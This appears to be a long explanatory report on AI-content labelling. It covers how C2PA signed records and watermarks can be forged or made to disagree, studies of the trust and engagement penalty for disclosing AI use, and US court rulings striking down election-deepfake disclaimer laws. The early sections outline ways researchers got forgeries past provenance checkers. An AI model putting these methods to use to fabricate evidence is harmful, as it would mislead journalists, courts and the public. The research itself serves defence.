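Google's Pixel phones were designed to be harder to fool. Each phone keeps its signing key in a protected chip, and Google issues certificates only if the phone passes a check for tampering. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel camera app had earned the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme.

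Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, showed that someone who exploits a flaw to take full control of the phone can't extract the signing key from its chip but can make the chip sign any picture. Google's check may not detect the compromise. Buchanan, a security researcher, published an AI image that the Content Credentials checker accepted as an unedited photograph from a Pixel. A video that no camera had recorded also appeared on YouTube with the notice "Captured with a camera". Google seems to have removed that notice, and Buchanan then posted a replacement video.

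Google can fix software flaws, although Buchanan found that working attacks sometimes appear before the fixes. Some attacks exploit the hardware itself, and Google can't realistically repair phones that people already own. Governments are among those with the most resources to exploit such flaws, and their forgeries could do the most damage. An ordinary user is less likely to bother, so a Pixel signature is still some evidence that a holiday photograph is genuine, though it is much weaker evidence for a picture that could start a riot.

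### Faults in the records and the checkers

Attackers can also exploit gaps in what a signature covers. Golaszewski and colleagues found that nothing in the signed data refers to the record's independent time-stamp, so someone can replace the time-stamp. The checkers they tested displayed the altered date without any warning that it might not be the original.

In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026), Buchanan kept a genuine time-stamp and changed the picture. The result shows a lottery ticket with the winning numbers for 28 August 2026, apparently photographed hours before the draw. The C2PA standard lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash. Buchanan left out the whole file, so editing the ticket afterwards didn't break the signature. None of the checkers Buchanan could find reported a problem.

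Checkers could easily reject a record that leaves out the whole file. Smaller omissions are harder to judge, because some file formats need them and a small change in the wrong place might alter the whole picture. Buchanan recommends that each format have a fixed list of the parts a signer may leave out.

This trick requires a dishonest signer, so an outsider can't use it on someone else's photograph. But an outsider can change any data that an honest signer left unprotected. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location out of the protected part of the file so that people can remove it for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location into a Pixel photograph, and an approved checker displayed it without detecting the change. Someone could use this method, without any AI, to make a photograph of a real flood appear to come from another town.

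Privacy is also why C2PA doesn't require checkers to look for revoked certificates. Under the permitted method, a checker asks an online service about a particular certificate, which could reveal to the service whose picture someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that making the check optional is a mistake, because a checker could download a list of all revoked certificates and search it privately. They seem to be right that privacy doesn't justify skipping the check.

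They also criticise the conformance programme for relying mainly on what companies report about their own products, without examining the code. They conclude that C2PA is promising but not ready for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

C2PA's published security model bases trust on the signer's identity, so a checker is supposed to decide how far to trust a signer such as Nikon. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't help a checker who never learns that Nikon has withdrawn its certificates. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, Google's Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA standard include some of the fixes they suggested, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

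Most of these faults matter little for AI disclosure, since someone who wants to hide AI use can simply delete the record.

### When two valid signals disagree

A picture can have a valid signed record and a watermark that point to different origins. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, created this situation with 500 AI images. They added an invisible watermark from Meta to each image and then made two signed copies of it. One copy's record disclosed that AI had created the image. The other's listed only an edit in a photo editor and left out the field for AI origin, an omission the standard allows.

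The public Content Credentials checker reported the first copy as AI-generated and the second as edited by a human, with no mention of AI. It did warn that the signer was unrecognised, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A trusted certificate would have avoided that warning. The checker didn't look for a watermark, so it couldn't detect the conflict.

Nemecek and colleagues then tested a simple joint check that compares both signals. The watermark holds 256 bits, and the check counted it as present if software recovered at least 75% of them correctly. A false alarm by chance is extremely unlikely, because guessing would get about half the bits right and 75% is eight standard deviations above that. The joint check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, which were seven versions each of 500 images. Some had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot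 before signing, and even the worst of those kept 90% of the bits.

The perfect score shows that comparing the signals is easy when both are intact. The researchers controlled the watermark and the signing, and they didn't include genuine photographs with forged watermarks. The joint check would find the same conflict in such a photograph but attribute it to the wrong signal.

A checker's best guess should depend on what the record actually claims.

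| Signed record | AI watermark | Most reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses AI | Found | AI-made or AI-edited, as the record describes |
| Discloses AI | Not found | AI was probably involved, and the watermark may be lost or may never have existed |
| Lists only ordinary edits | Found | AI was probably involved before those edits |
| Claims camera capture | Found | Disputed, because AI may have edited the photograph or one signal may be false |
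| None | Found | AI was probably involved |
| None | Not found | Nothing about the picture's origin |

If the record merely fails to mention AI, the watermark deserves more weight, because leaving out a field takes no effort and forging a watermark takes at least some. The omission may also be innocent, since photo-editing software can sign an edit without checking where the picture came from.

A record that lists a camera as the image's source is harder to dismiss. The photographer may have used an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a genuine picture, so both the record and the signal of AI use could be correct. Otherwise, the checker needs more evidence, such as the original file, other photographs of the same scene, or a search of the AI company's fingerprint database. If checkers automatically trusted one of the two signals, forgers would know which one to fake.

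*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), evaluates signed records, watermarks and fingerprints for images, audio and video. Nemecek and colleagues, citing research on media integrity, say that confident verification requires several signals that agree. Microsoft's summary of the report, *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, stresses that the methods serve different purposes and offer different levels of protection.

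Combining methods helps most if an attacker has to defeat each one separately. It helps less if one method depends on another, such as when a watermark links to a stored record.

### Making real recordings easier to deny

The liar's dividend is the ability of dishonest people to dismiss genuine evidence as fake because convincing fakes exist. They could do this before generative AI. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, writes that the human rights group WITNESS and its partners began building tools for verifiable photographs and videos about fifteen years ago, in response to claims that real footage from places such as Syria was false.

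A forged watermark can seem to support a denial that a photograph is genuine. Suppose a resident photographs a flood, and the mayor wants to hide how badly the town's defences failed. An aide could add an AI watermark to a copy of the photograph and invite reporters to test it. *Reject and Report* warns of this use of forgery.

The resident could produce the original, which has no watermark, but the aide could reply that somebody had removed the watermark. The work by Goonatilake and Ateniese suggests a partial answer, since removal usually leaves traces and an original without them would support the resident. Photographs of the same flood by other people would probably convince more reporters than any statistical test.

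A signed record from the camera, which Apple's Reference Image is designed to provide, would help the resident too. Gregory welcomes the feature, having argued for something like it for more than a decade. But InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers questioned how much it proves, since someone can photograph a screen. Before the launch, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control over hardware and software would push attackers towards photographing screens. Sony's test for a three-dimensional subject addresses this problem, but only for people with a camera that supports it.

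Published attacks on signatures can also help the mayor cast doubt on the resident's photograph, even if it has a valid signature. The mayor can point out that a Nikon camera and a Pixel phone have both signed fakes. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the resident's picture, and attacking a phone takes some effort, but the mayor only needs to make people unsure.

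## What people lose when they disclose AI use

Some people leave out or remove an AI disclosure because they expect to be judged less favourably for it. An illustrator who used an image generator for the background of a poster, for example, may expect clients to think less of the poster if they know. The disclosure penalty is a lower judgement of the same work, or of its author, because someone stated that AI was involved.

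To measure the penalty for disclosing AI use, researchers have to keep the work the same and change only what people are told about it. Otherwise, they could mistake a reaction to bad work for a reaction to the disclosure. AI-made posts, for example, might get fewer likes because many of them are dull, whether or not they are labeled.

People may have good reason to rate identical work lower when they learn that AI was involved. Someone who pays for a portrait may want an artist's time and attention as well as a good likeness. Experiments that measure how much disclosure changes people's judgement can't settle whether the change is justified.

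### Trust in the person who discloses

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that disclosure reduced trust in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less.

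Trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result. It also fell among participants who knew AI well and used it often.

Schilke and Reimann argue in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work looks less legitimate when its author mentions that AI did some of it. This explanation fits the designers well but the professor less well, because a student may reasonably care whether anyone read the essay, even if the grade would have been the same.

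### Likes and the bond with a creator

Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran two online experiments, with 325 and 371 participants. Participants viewed Instagram profiles with pictures labeled "human-created", "AI-enhanced" or "AI-generated". The content was identical under each label, according to Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an account from Copenhagen Business School. Some posts were emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset, and others were informative, such as a product description. The table shows how much lower emotional engagement was when the same content had an AI label instead of the human one.

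| Type of post | "AI-enhanced" | "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| Informative | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

These large effects probably overstate what a creator would lose in a feed. Instagram posts don't normally have a "human-created" label, so part of each gap may be a bonus for that label rather than a penalty for the AI label. Participants were also more likely to notice the labels than someone scrolling on a phone.

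Seeger and colleagues also tested the timing of the label on emotional posts. When people saw a post before learning that AI had enhanced it, the penalty shrank by about 13 points. Delaying the label made no difference for fully AI-generated posts. Wessel suggests that viewers of fully generated posts feel misled, whereas viewers of enhanced posts can still see what the person contributed.

The best evidence from a real platform comes from TikTok. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) analysed engagement there after the platform introduced its disclosure policy, and also ran eight preregistered experiments. Across 1,135,817 TikTok posts from 8,650 accounts, those with a disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% fewer comments and shares combined, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*.

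TikTok's labelled and unlabelled posts are different posts, so the field data alone can't rule out a difference in quality. The experiments help address this and suggest a cause. Carney and colleagues found that the loss came from viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI didn't explain it. The effect disappeared when the AI tool seemed complicated to use.

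This may explain why Wittenberg and colleagues found no significant change in liking when they labeled misleading news-style posts "AI-Generated". Few people feel a bond with whoever posted a political picture, so a label has far less to damage than it does for a travel influencer.

### Pictures and poems

Experiments on art usually show everyone the same work and change only the stated author. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites one in which 565 people gave lower ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were presented as AI-generated.

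People seem to apply a similar penalty to unlabelled work, based on their own guesses. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. Among the 9,152 who also named and judged a favourite, 76.6% thought a human had made it. Other people judged the same pictures to be human-made only 54.6% of the time. The pattern was about as strong for favourites that were actually AI-made.

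People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person painted it, or their enjoyment may lead them to conclude that a person painted it. Chen and colleagues can't distinguish the two explanations with these data, although some participants gave the second one in their own words.

Many people who disliked AI art in general still liked particular examples. Among those with the most negative opinion of it, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the most positive opinion. In every opinion group, at least a third of people had an AI-made favourite that they believed was made by a human. If those pictures had been honestly labelled, these people would have learned something they didn't want to know, and the artists would have suffered for it.

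Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. The AI poems got higher ratings on average. But poems that people believed were written by humans scored higher than those they believed were written by AI. This gap was about as large as the effect of telling other participants who the author was.

### Money

Since 29 August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter has required creators to state whether and how they used AI in a "Use of AI" section on the project's page. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the change. They counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a term such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT", and they used the other projects to estimate what would have happened without the rule. After the change,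 AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money than that estimate (the standard error implies a range of roughly 28 to 49%) and had 23.9% fewer backers.

This comparison doesn't isolate the disclosure penalty as cleanly as an experiment would. About 15% of all the projects used an AI term, but only about 6% of those that ended after the change had a disclosure, so many AI-related projects probably disclosed nothing. The projects themselves also changed. Generative AI spread quickly during that year, and if it attracted hastier creators, their projects would have raised less money regardless of the rule. Still, the two groups had followed similar trends before the change, so the rule is a plausible cause of at least part of the drop.

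Advertisers have measured losses too. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field test in which disclosure cut the share of people who clicked by about 31.5%. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports a drop of 2.23 percentage points from eight studies that included data from Meta. The two figures can't be compared directly because the first is relative to the original click rate and the second is an absolute difference. The effect in the eight studies was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the ad emphasised machine efficiency, which again suggests that people react to missing human effort.

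### When disclosure costs nothing or helps

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) found no average penalty. The study showed 2,870 adults in the United Kingdom a real article from the news site The Conversation, with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Half of the participants in each image group saw a credit or an AI label under the picture. Participants then chose whether to receive the site's newsletter, and between 36.5% and 39.3% of each of the four groups said yes. The experiment was large enough to rule out average changes of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

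One reason the publisher faced no penalty is that the label, a small line of text, did little to inform readers that the image was AI-generated. Of the people who saw the labelled AI image, 51.6% said afterwards that it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who saw it without a label.

People who believed the picture was AI-made, rightly or wrongly, were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter. Adena and colleagues conclude that this belief reduced demand. But participants gave their opinion of the picture after deciding about the newsletter, and the results on favourite pictures suggest that people's preferences can also affect what they believe. Those who disliked the article may have been more likely to suspect that its photograph was AI-made.

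TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports another null result, from the research company MediaScience. A disclaimer during the first three seconds of a video ad raised awareness of AI by 28%, and one that stayed on screen throughout raised it by 36%. Neither disclaimer hurt the ad's performance, and people remembered ads with a text label better than those without one. This is rare evidence about labels placed over the content, and it suggests a noticeable label doesn't always cause a loss.

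Disclosure can even attract people. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure increased engagement but lowered the perceived quality of the content. Curiosity may explain the increase. *AI-Generated or AI-Modified* reports on a focus group of 14 people in which some thought posts with an AI label were trendier, while others took them for advertisements.

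In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 users of a car-shopping site in Asia to different versions of a page that summarised customers' reviews. When a summary listed both strengths and weaknesses, adding the label "AI-Generated" raised requests for a dealer appointment from 2.51% to 2.97% of the cars people viewed. However, purchases fell from 70 to 38 in groups of similar size.

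Choi and colleagues think shoppers took both the praise and the criticism more seriously because they saw the AI as having processed a great many reviews. The praise made a car seem worth a visit, and the criticism mattered more when shoppers were deciding whether to spend about $62,000. When summaries contained only praise, the label barely changed purchases. If this explanation is right, the seller lost sales because people trusted the AI text more, which is nearly the opposite of what happened to the graphic designers.

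### Does disclosure punish honesty?

These losses support a common argument against relying on people to disclose their own AI use:

1. People who disclose AI use lose trust, attention or money.
2. They can expect to lose less by staying silent.
3. Many of them therefore stay silent.
4. Labels end up mostly on the work of scrupulous people, and they pay for it.

The evidence suggests that people lose something by disclosing AI use, but not in every setting. They lose the most where audiences value a person's effort or feel a bond with the author, as with art, design and personal posts. A news site may lose almost nothing by disclosing AI use in an illustration.

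Whether people lose less trust by staying silent depends on the risk of exposure. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use, for example with an AI detector. They suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy, but that conclusion also requires knowing how likely exposure is. If disclosure reduces trust by *d*, exposure reduces it by *e* and the chance of exposure is *p*, silence loses less trust on average whenever *p* is less than *d*/*e*. With a loss of 20% for disclosing and, say, 30% for exposure, silence loses less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds.

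The chance of exposure for a single piece of work is usually much lower than that. Dibia cites six experiments with 4,600 participants in which people recognised AI-written descriptions of a person only 50 to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. The risk grows over a long career. If each job has a 5% chance of exposure, a designer who stays silent about 20 jobs has a 64% chance of being exposed at least once, and a single exposure could damage the designer's reputation with every client.

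There is good evidence that many people don't disclose their AI use, but less evidence about why. Dibia cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels. Books with a substantial amount of detected AI text sold on a commercial scale, and none of them disclosed it. The novelists may have feared a penalty, or may have seen no need to mention something that readers hadn't asked about. The financial motive is easier to see in advertising. *AI Disguise*, a study of more than 16 billion online ad displays, found that AI-made images attracted more clicks than human-made ones only if they didn't look like AI.

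The conclusion that labels single out scrupulous people is strongest for labels that rely on creators to declare their AI use. Automatic labels depend less on honesty. A tool that signs its files labels a careless user's work too, though a careful deceiver can avoid the label by using another tool. This is still unfair to some honest people, but it doesn't penalize them for being honest.

A machine-readable mark also changes the incentives, because it raises the chance of exposure without announcing the AI use to every viewer. The author faces consequences only if somebody checks. Meta's decision in December to limit the reach of undeclared realistic AI content has a similar purpose, since it penalizes people who don't disclose. But that kind of penalty also gives people a reason to strip the mark.

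### Suspicion of people who don't use AI

When people expect some AI users to stay silent, they may trust everyone who stays silent less. Suppose 60 of 100 designers use AI and only 20 admit it. Half of the 80 silent designers are then AI users. A client who knows these numbers, and who would trust a known AI user 20% less than a non-user, has reason to trust every silent designer 10% less. Designers who disclose then lose only about 10 percentage points more trust than those who stay silent, but the 40 designers who don't use AI also lose 10%.

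In an experiment by Adena and colleagues, 47.2% of people who saw a real photograph without a credit said it was AI-generated. Adding the photographer's name and agency lowered the share only to 42.9%.

Readers voice similar suspicions about books. Dibia studied 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, and 4.4% of them suggested that AI had written the book. The figure was 35.1% for books about generative AI, but that was only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening books came second at 5.7%, partly because of AI-made pictures and authors who apparently didn't exist. Some reviewers cited concrete evidence of this kind, but others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing, a charge that an author who didn't use AI can't easily disprove.

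### How much AI use is worth mentioning

Meta's "Made with AI" label, which photographers objected to, did not distinguish between a photo of a real flood with a lamp post removed using AI and a flood scene generated entirely by AI. The replacement label, "AI info", doesn't either. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* notes that the panel behind the current label can explain whether AI created the content or only modified it, but few people open it.

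An inaccurate label can also increase the penalty for disclosure. In experiments by Seeger and colleagues, the "AI-enhanced" label reduced engagement about half as much as "AI-generated" did. Wang and Liang found that heavier AI involvement increased the loss on Kickstarter. A photographer who only retouched a lamp post but gets the "AI-generated" label is therefore penalized for something the AI didn't do.

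European law tries to exempt minor edits from disclosure. The AI Act's duty to add machine-readable marks doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's material. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) points out that the visible label has a threshold too. Noise reduction, colour correction and automatic subtitles may not turn a recording into a deepfake, so may not require disclosure.

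Sekwenz argues that the test should be whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content". That is better than measuring how much of the picture has changed, because noise reduction can alter every pixel of a flood photograph without changing what it shows, while replacing the town's name on a road sign alters very few pixels and makes the photograph false. But software can count changed pixels much more easily than it can judge meaning. Removing the lamp post is an in-between case, since it hardly matters in a picture about flooding but could matter a lot in an insurance claim for the lamp post.

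For content above the threshold, a March 2026 draft of the EU's code of practice proposed two versions of an icon. "AI GENERATED" was for content with no human-made elements and no human editorial control apart from the prompt. "AI MODIFIED" was for existing human-made content partly altered with AI. Some work fits neither description well. An illustrator who spends two days repainting an AI-generated street can't use "AI GENERATED" without leaving out that work, or "AI MODIFIED" without implying that their own picture came first.

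### Room for an explanation

More detail can reduce the penalty. On Kickstarter, projects lost less if their disclosures were specific about what the AI did, or sounded personal and honest, and lost more if the disclosures were very enthusiastic. In follow-up experiments, Wang and Liang found that specific explanations made creators seem more competent and raised less suspicion of deceptive claims about AI. Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell with softer wording, which is consistent with a smaller penalty. Also, anyone can easily write "I used AI only for proofreading", whether or not it's true.

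Adding detail to a disclosure may help less in a feed. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested basic, moderate and very detailed labels on AI-generated images with 105 participants. Participants found the more detailed labels more transparent, but the added detail didn't change their intention to engage. Every image was AI-generated, so the labels couldn't show that a person had done most of the work.

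The carriers differ greatly in how much detail they can hold.

| Carrier | Room for detail about AI use | Who gets the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Burned-in label | A few words, such as "AI modified" | Anyone who sees the picture and notices |
| Spoken notice | A sentence or two, at the cost of the listener's time | Anyone listening at that moment |
| Platform label | A few words, with an explanation behind a click | Users of that platform, and mostly just the few words |
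| Watermark | Often only a sign that a tool was involved, sometimes a short code | Anyone with access to the detector |
| Ordinary metadata | The type of source, the AI system, the prompt | Anyone with the original file and suitable software |
| Signed provenance record | A list of edits and the tools that made them | Anyone with the record and a C2PA checker |
| Fingerprint database | None in the fingerprint, but it can lead to a full record | Anyone with access to the database |

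A 256-bit watermark, like the one from Meta that Nemecek and colleagues used, could hold 32 ordinary characters. "AI removed a lamp post" would fit, but developers normally use the space for an identifier.

A photographer who uses AI to edit one small area of a picture can best defend it with a signed record, which can show that a camera took the picture and how little AI changed. But if the editing tool also adds a watermark, a screenshot may keep the watermark and lose the record. A platform that finds the watermark then can't tell how little AI was used, so it may give a photograph of a real flood the same label as a generated image.

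## Disclaimers that alter the work, and compelled speech

A burned-in label or spoken notice becomes part of the work, so the creator can't show the work without it. A photographer whose picture gets the wrong platform label, by contrast, can still show people the picture without the label. Only visible in-band disclosure has this drawback, which would remain even if audiences thought no less of work made with AI. In the United States, requiring a burned-in label by law also raises a constitutional question, because people would have to put specified content in their own pictures and recordings.

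### Five hard cases

Parodies often need the audience to believe them for a moment. A politician on screen begins an ordinary speech, then says something no politician would admit, and the viewer laughs on realising it's fake. If a label appears from the first frame, the viewer never believes the speech and much of the joke is lost. A label at the end would preserve the joke, but anyone who reposts only the first ten seconds would leave the label out.

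Suppose a disaster film uses the AI-made flooded street as a backdrop. Cinema audiences already know that the story is invented, so a label across the shot would tell them little and break the illusion. The closing credits could give the same information with almost no disruption. However, someone could cut out the shot and post it as news footage, without the title and story that showed it was fiction.

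On a phone, a label big enough to read takes up much of the picture in a short video and competes for space with the captions that people need when they watch without sound.

A spoken notice in a song covers or delays some of the music every time the song plays. A streaming service could put the notice beside the title instead, but people who hear the song in a shop won't see it.

A phone call has no credits or web page, so the caller has to speak the notice. "This is an automated assistant" takes about three seconds to say, doesn't spoil a work, and may be the only way for the other person to learn that they're talking to an AI. The burden is heavier for someone who has lost their voice to illness and speaks through an AI one, because a stranger who hears the notice might take them for a machine and hang up.

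### The Harris parody and California's label rule

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice says "I was selected as the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. But the Associated Press reported that Elon Musk reposted it without saying it was parody, so Kohls's disclosure didn't reach everyone who saw the video.

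California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes on 17 September 2024, and Kohls sued the same day.

One of the laws, AB 2839, let anyone who received certain deceptive election content sue over it. The content had to look authentic and be reasonably likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result. The law exempted satire and parody only if they included the sentence "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", or the equivalent for a picture or recording. In a video, the sentence had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

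Suppose the biggest caption in a vertical phone video fits 12 characters across the screen. The required sentence has 64 characters, including spaces, so it would need six lines. With ordinary lettering, those lines would cover about 60% of the screen's height throughout the video. The video's creator could shrink the sentence only by shrinking the other text.

### Zauderer and NIFLA

US courts judge a compulsory notice partly by the kind of speech it must accompany. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure. Under the Zauderer test, a government can make advertisers include factual, uncontroversial information about what they are selling. The requirement must be reasonably related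 to an aim such as preventing deception and must not be unduly burdensome.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited the *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including some that opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no licence. The Supreme Court found that both rules probably violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. *Zauderer* didn't cover the notice for licensed clinics, because it concerned the state's services and a highly controversial subject. The notice for unlicensed centres was too burdensome even under *Zauderer*. For example, an unlicensed centre's billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government notice in as many as 13 languages.

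| Speech that must include the notice | Usual test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial advertising, for facts about the product | Zauderer | A reasonable link to its aim, and no undue burden |
| Campaign spending, such as who paid for an ad | Exacting scrutiny | A substantial link to an important aim |
| Most other speech, including political satire | Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |

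"AI-generated" is a fact about how something was made, so a label on a product advertisement may well pass the Zauderer test. Kohls wasn't advertising a product, so California instead compared its label to campaign finance disclosures, which courts judge by the middle test.

### Why the label failed

Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked AB 2839 in October 2024. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) made the block permanent that August. Mendez rejected the comparison with campaign finance because satirists work in a creative setting, where any required words intrude on the work. He therefore applied strict scrutiny.

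Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But he found that the label would drown out the satirists' message, since it would often fill the whole screen, and wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke". He cited an earlier case in which an appeals court had rejected San Francisco's plan for a health warning covering 20% of each advertisement for sugary drinks.

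California asked Mendez to remove the size rule and keep the rest. He refused, partly because the remaining label would apply to satire and not to content meant to deceive. The law was also flawed because it covered fakes that harmed a candidate but not ones that flattered one, allowed almost anyone to sue, and was so vague that the state's lawyer wouldn't say whether it covered the Harris video.

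A small label on all realistic AI content would avoid several of these faults. But it would still compel speech and, on Mendez's reading of the precedents, face strict scrutiny outside commercial speech. The ruling therefore weighs against compulsory labels on satire, but it doesn't settle whether a more modest and general rule would survive.

The state's best reply was its expert's argument that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter and tend to stick in people's minds. California pointed to robocalls that appeared to come from President Biden and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. The other side's expert said that fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes already worked on a large scale. Mendez held that California hadn't shown such alternatives would fail.

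Experimental evidence partly supports both sides. In Clark and Lewandowsky's studies, a video of a fake confession influenced people even when they knew it was fake, which suggests that corrections often come too late. But those people had read the warning before watching, so the result also casts doubt on how much a label would achieve.

California also had trouble explaining which parodies needed a label. It argued that the law didn't cover the satirists' videos because parody doesn't claim to be authentic, but it had earlier said that a voter could have believed the Harris video. A parody that fools people most needs a label, but a label may also spoil that kind of parody most.

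The permanent order protects only Kohls and two other plaintiffs, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert. It is the latest ruling on AB 2839 listed in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case history. The companion law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. The court struck it down earlier in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. The appeal briefs from early 2026 concern AB 2655.

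### Rulings in 2026

On 30 January 2026 a federal court struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law, which required a more intrusive notice than California's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) lists the requirements. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters as large as the largest other text. In an audio recording, someone had to read it aloud at the beginning and the end. Anyone who altered existing media, possibly even for a ten-second joke, also had to direct the audience to the originals.

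The judge, Shanlyn Park, objected mainly to the underlying ban, which covered content that merely risked harming a candidate or changing votes. She thought counter-speech, public education and existing laws were less restrictive options. She said little in the published extracts about the size of the notice. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, calls the result a victory for satirical commentary.

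Montana's law exempts satire without requiring a label, so it is a better test of that kind of exemption. Former state legislator Dan Bartel and his political committee sent voters leaflets with altered images of politicians holding pride flags. Another leaflet showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Printed leaflets have no metadata or platform page, so any disclosure had to be in-band.

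On 20 August, the day before the court heard Bartel's case, the state's commissioner dismissed the politicians' complaints because the images were humorous or outlandish enough to be satire (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). An exemption is less reassuring if a satirist has to go through an investigation to benefit from it.

Montana required a disclaimer on AI content meant to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive voters in non-exempt ads that ran within 60 days of an election, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). On 16 September, Judge Susan Watters temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee. This let them run the ads they had planned for the general election, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026).

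A federal court may next block the disclaimer that New Mexico scripted for deceptive political ads. The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026), filed in August, asks the court to do so.

Disclosure requirements for AI companies have fared better so far. xAI, which developed Grok, failed to persuade a district court to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. The state was defending that result on appeal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A company's description of its own product resembles the lawyer's advertisement in Zauderer much more than a parody does.

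### Campaign fakes that aren't jokes

The rulings protect satirists, but people can also use AI to deceive voters, as with the New Hampshire robocalls. Anyone who believed the calls might have stayed home instead of voting. The caller would have lost only the false impression by disclosing that the voice was fake.

But not every undisclosed use of AI is deceptive. A campaign might generate a generic street scene instead of using stock footage, and a label on it would tell voters little about the candidate.

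In the 2026 midterm elections, many campaigns may have had no duty to disclose either kind of use. Shapanka notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among the states. A law narrower than California's could cover fabricated speech by real candidates and exempt stock footage and obvious jokes, though someone would still have to decide which jokes qualified.

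### Smaller notices and other places for them

The EU's AI Act relaxes its disclosure requirement for deepfakes in "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" works. Deployers, the people or organisations using the AI system professionally, must still disclose the AI content, but in a manner that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". A film could presumably do this in its credits, and a parody in the caption beside the video.

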